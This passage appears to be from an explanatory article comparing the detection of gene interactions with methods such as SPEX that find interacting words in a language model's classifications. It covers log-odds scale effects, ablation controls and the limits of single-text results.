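Whether two words appear to interact can depend on the scale, as it does for genes. SPEX uses log-odds for yes-or-no classifications, so two words that each multiply the odds of "positive" by a fixed factor have additive effects. On the probability scale, the same words could appear to interact, like the two disease variants in the opening section.

Searches that use trees still depend on smaller effects. In samples from two tasks, Butler and colleagues found that more than 80% of the smaller sets expected alongside a strong interaction were also strong, and their trees exploit this pattern. They could miss an interaction with no smaller effects to guide the first splits, just as iRF can miss an evenly balanced "exclusive or".

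Control pairs are as necessary here as in the heart study, but they take far less work to test. Researchers can check whether two words interact in a full text by running the model four times: with the text intact, without the first word, without the second, and without both. They can do the same for hundreds of random pairs with similar separate effects to see how unusual the reported pair is.

Other difficulties of the genetic work largely disappear. Researchers choose which words to hide, so they can hide words independently of one another and create combinations that would be rare in ordinary text. Because they control the whole input, an unmeasured neighbour cannot create the false appearance of an interaction. A fixed model also gives essentially the same score each time it processes an input, without the differences between batches that complicate cell experiments.

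However, a SPEX result applies to one text, whereas a claim about genes is meant to hold across many cells or people. To show that a model generally treats "never fails" as praise, researchers would need to test many different sentences. Each sentence would be like a batch in the heart-cell experiment, so thousands of runs on one sentence could not make up for testing only a few sentences.
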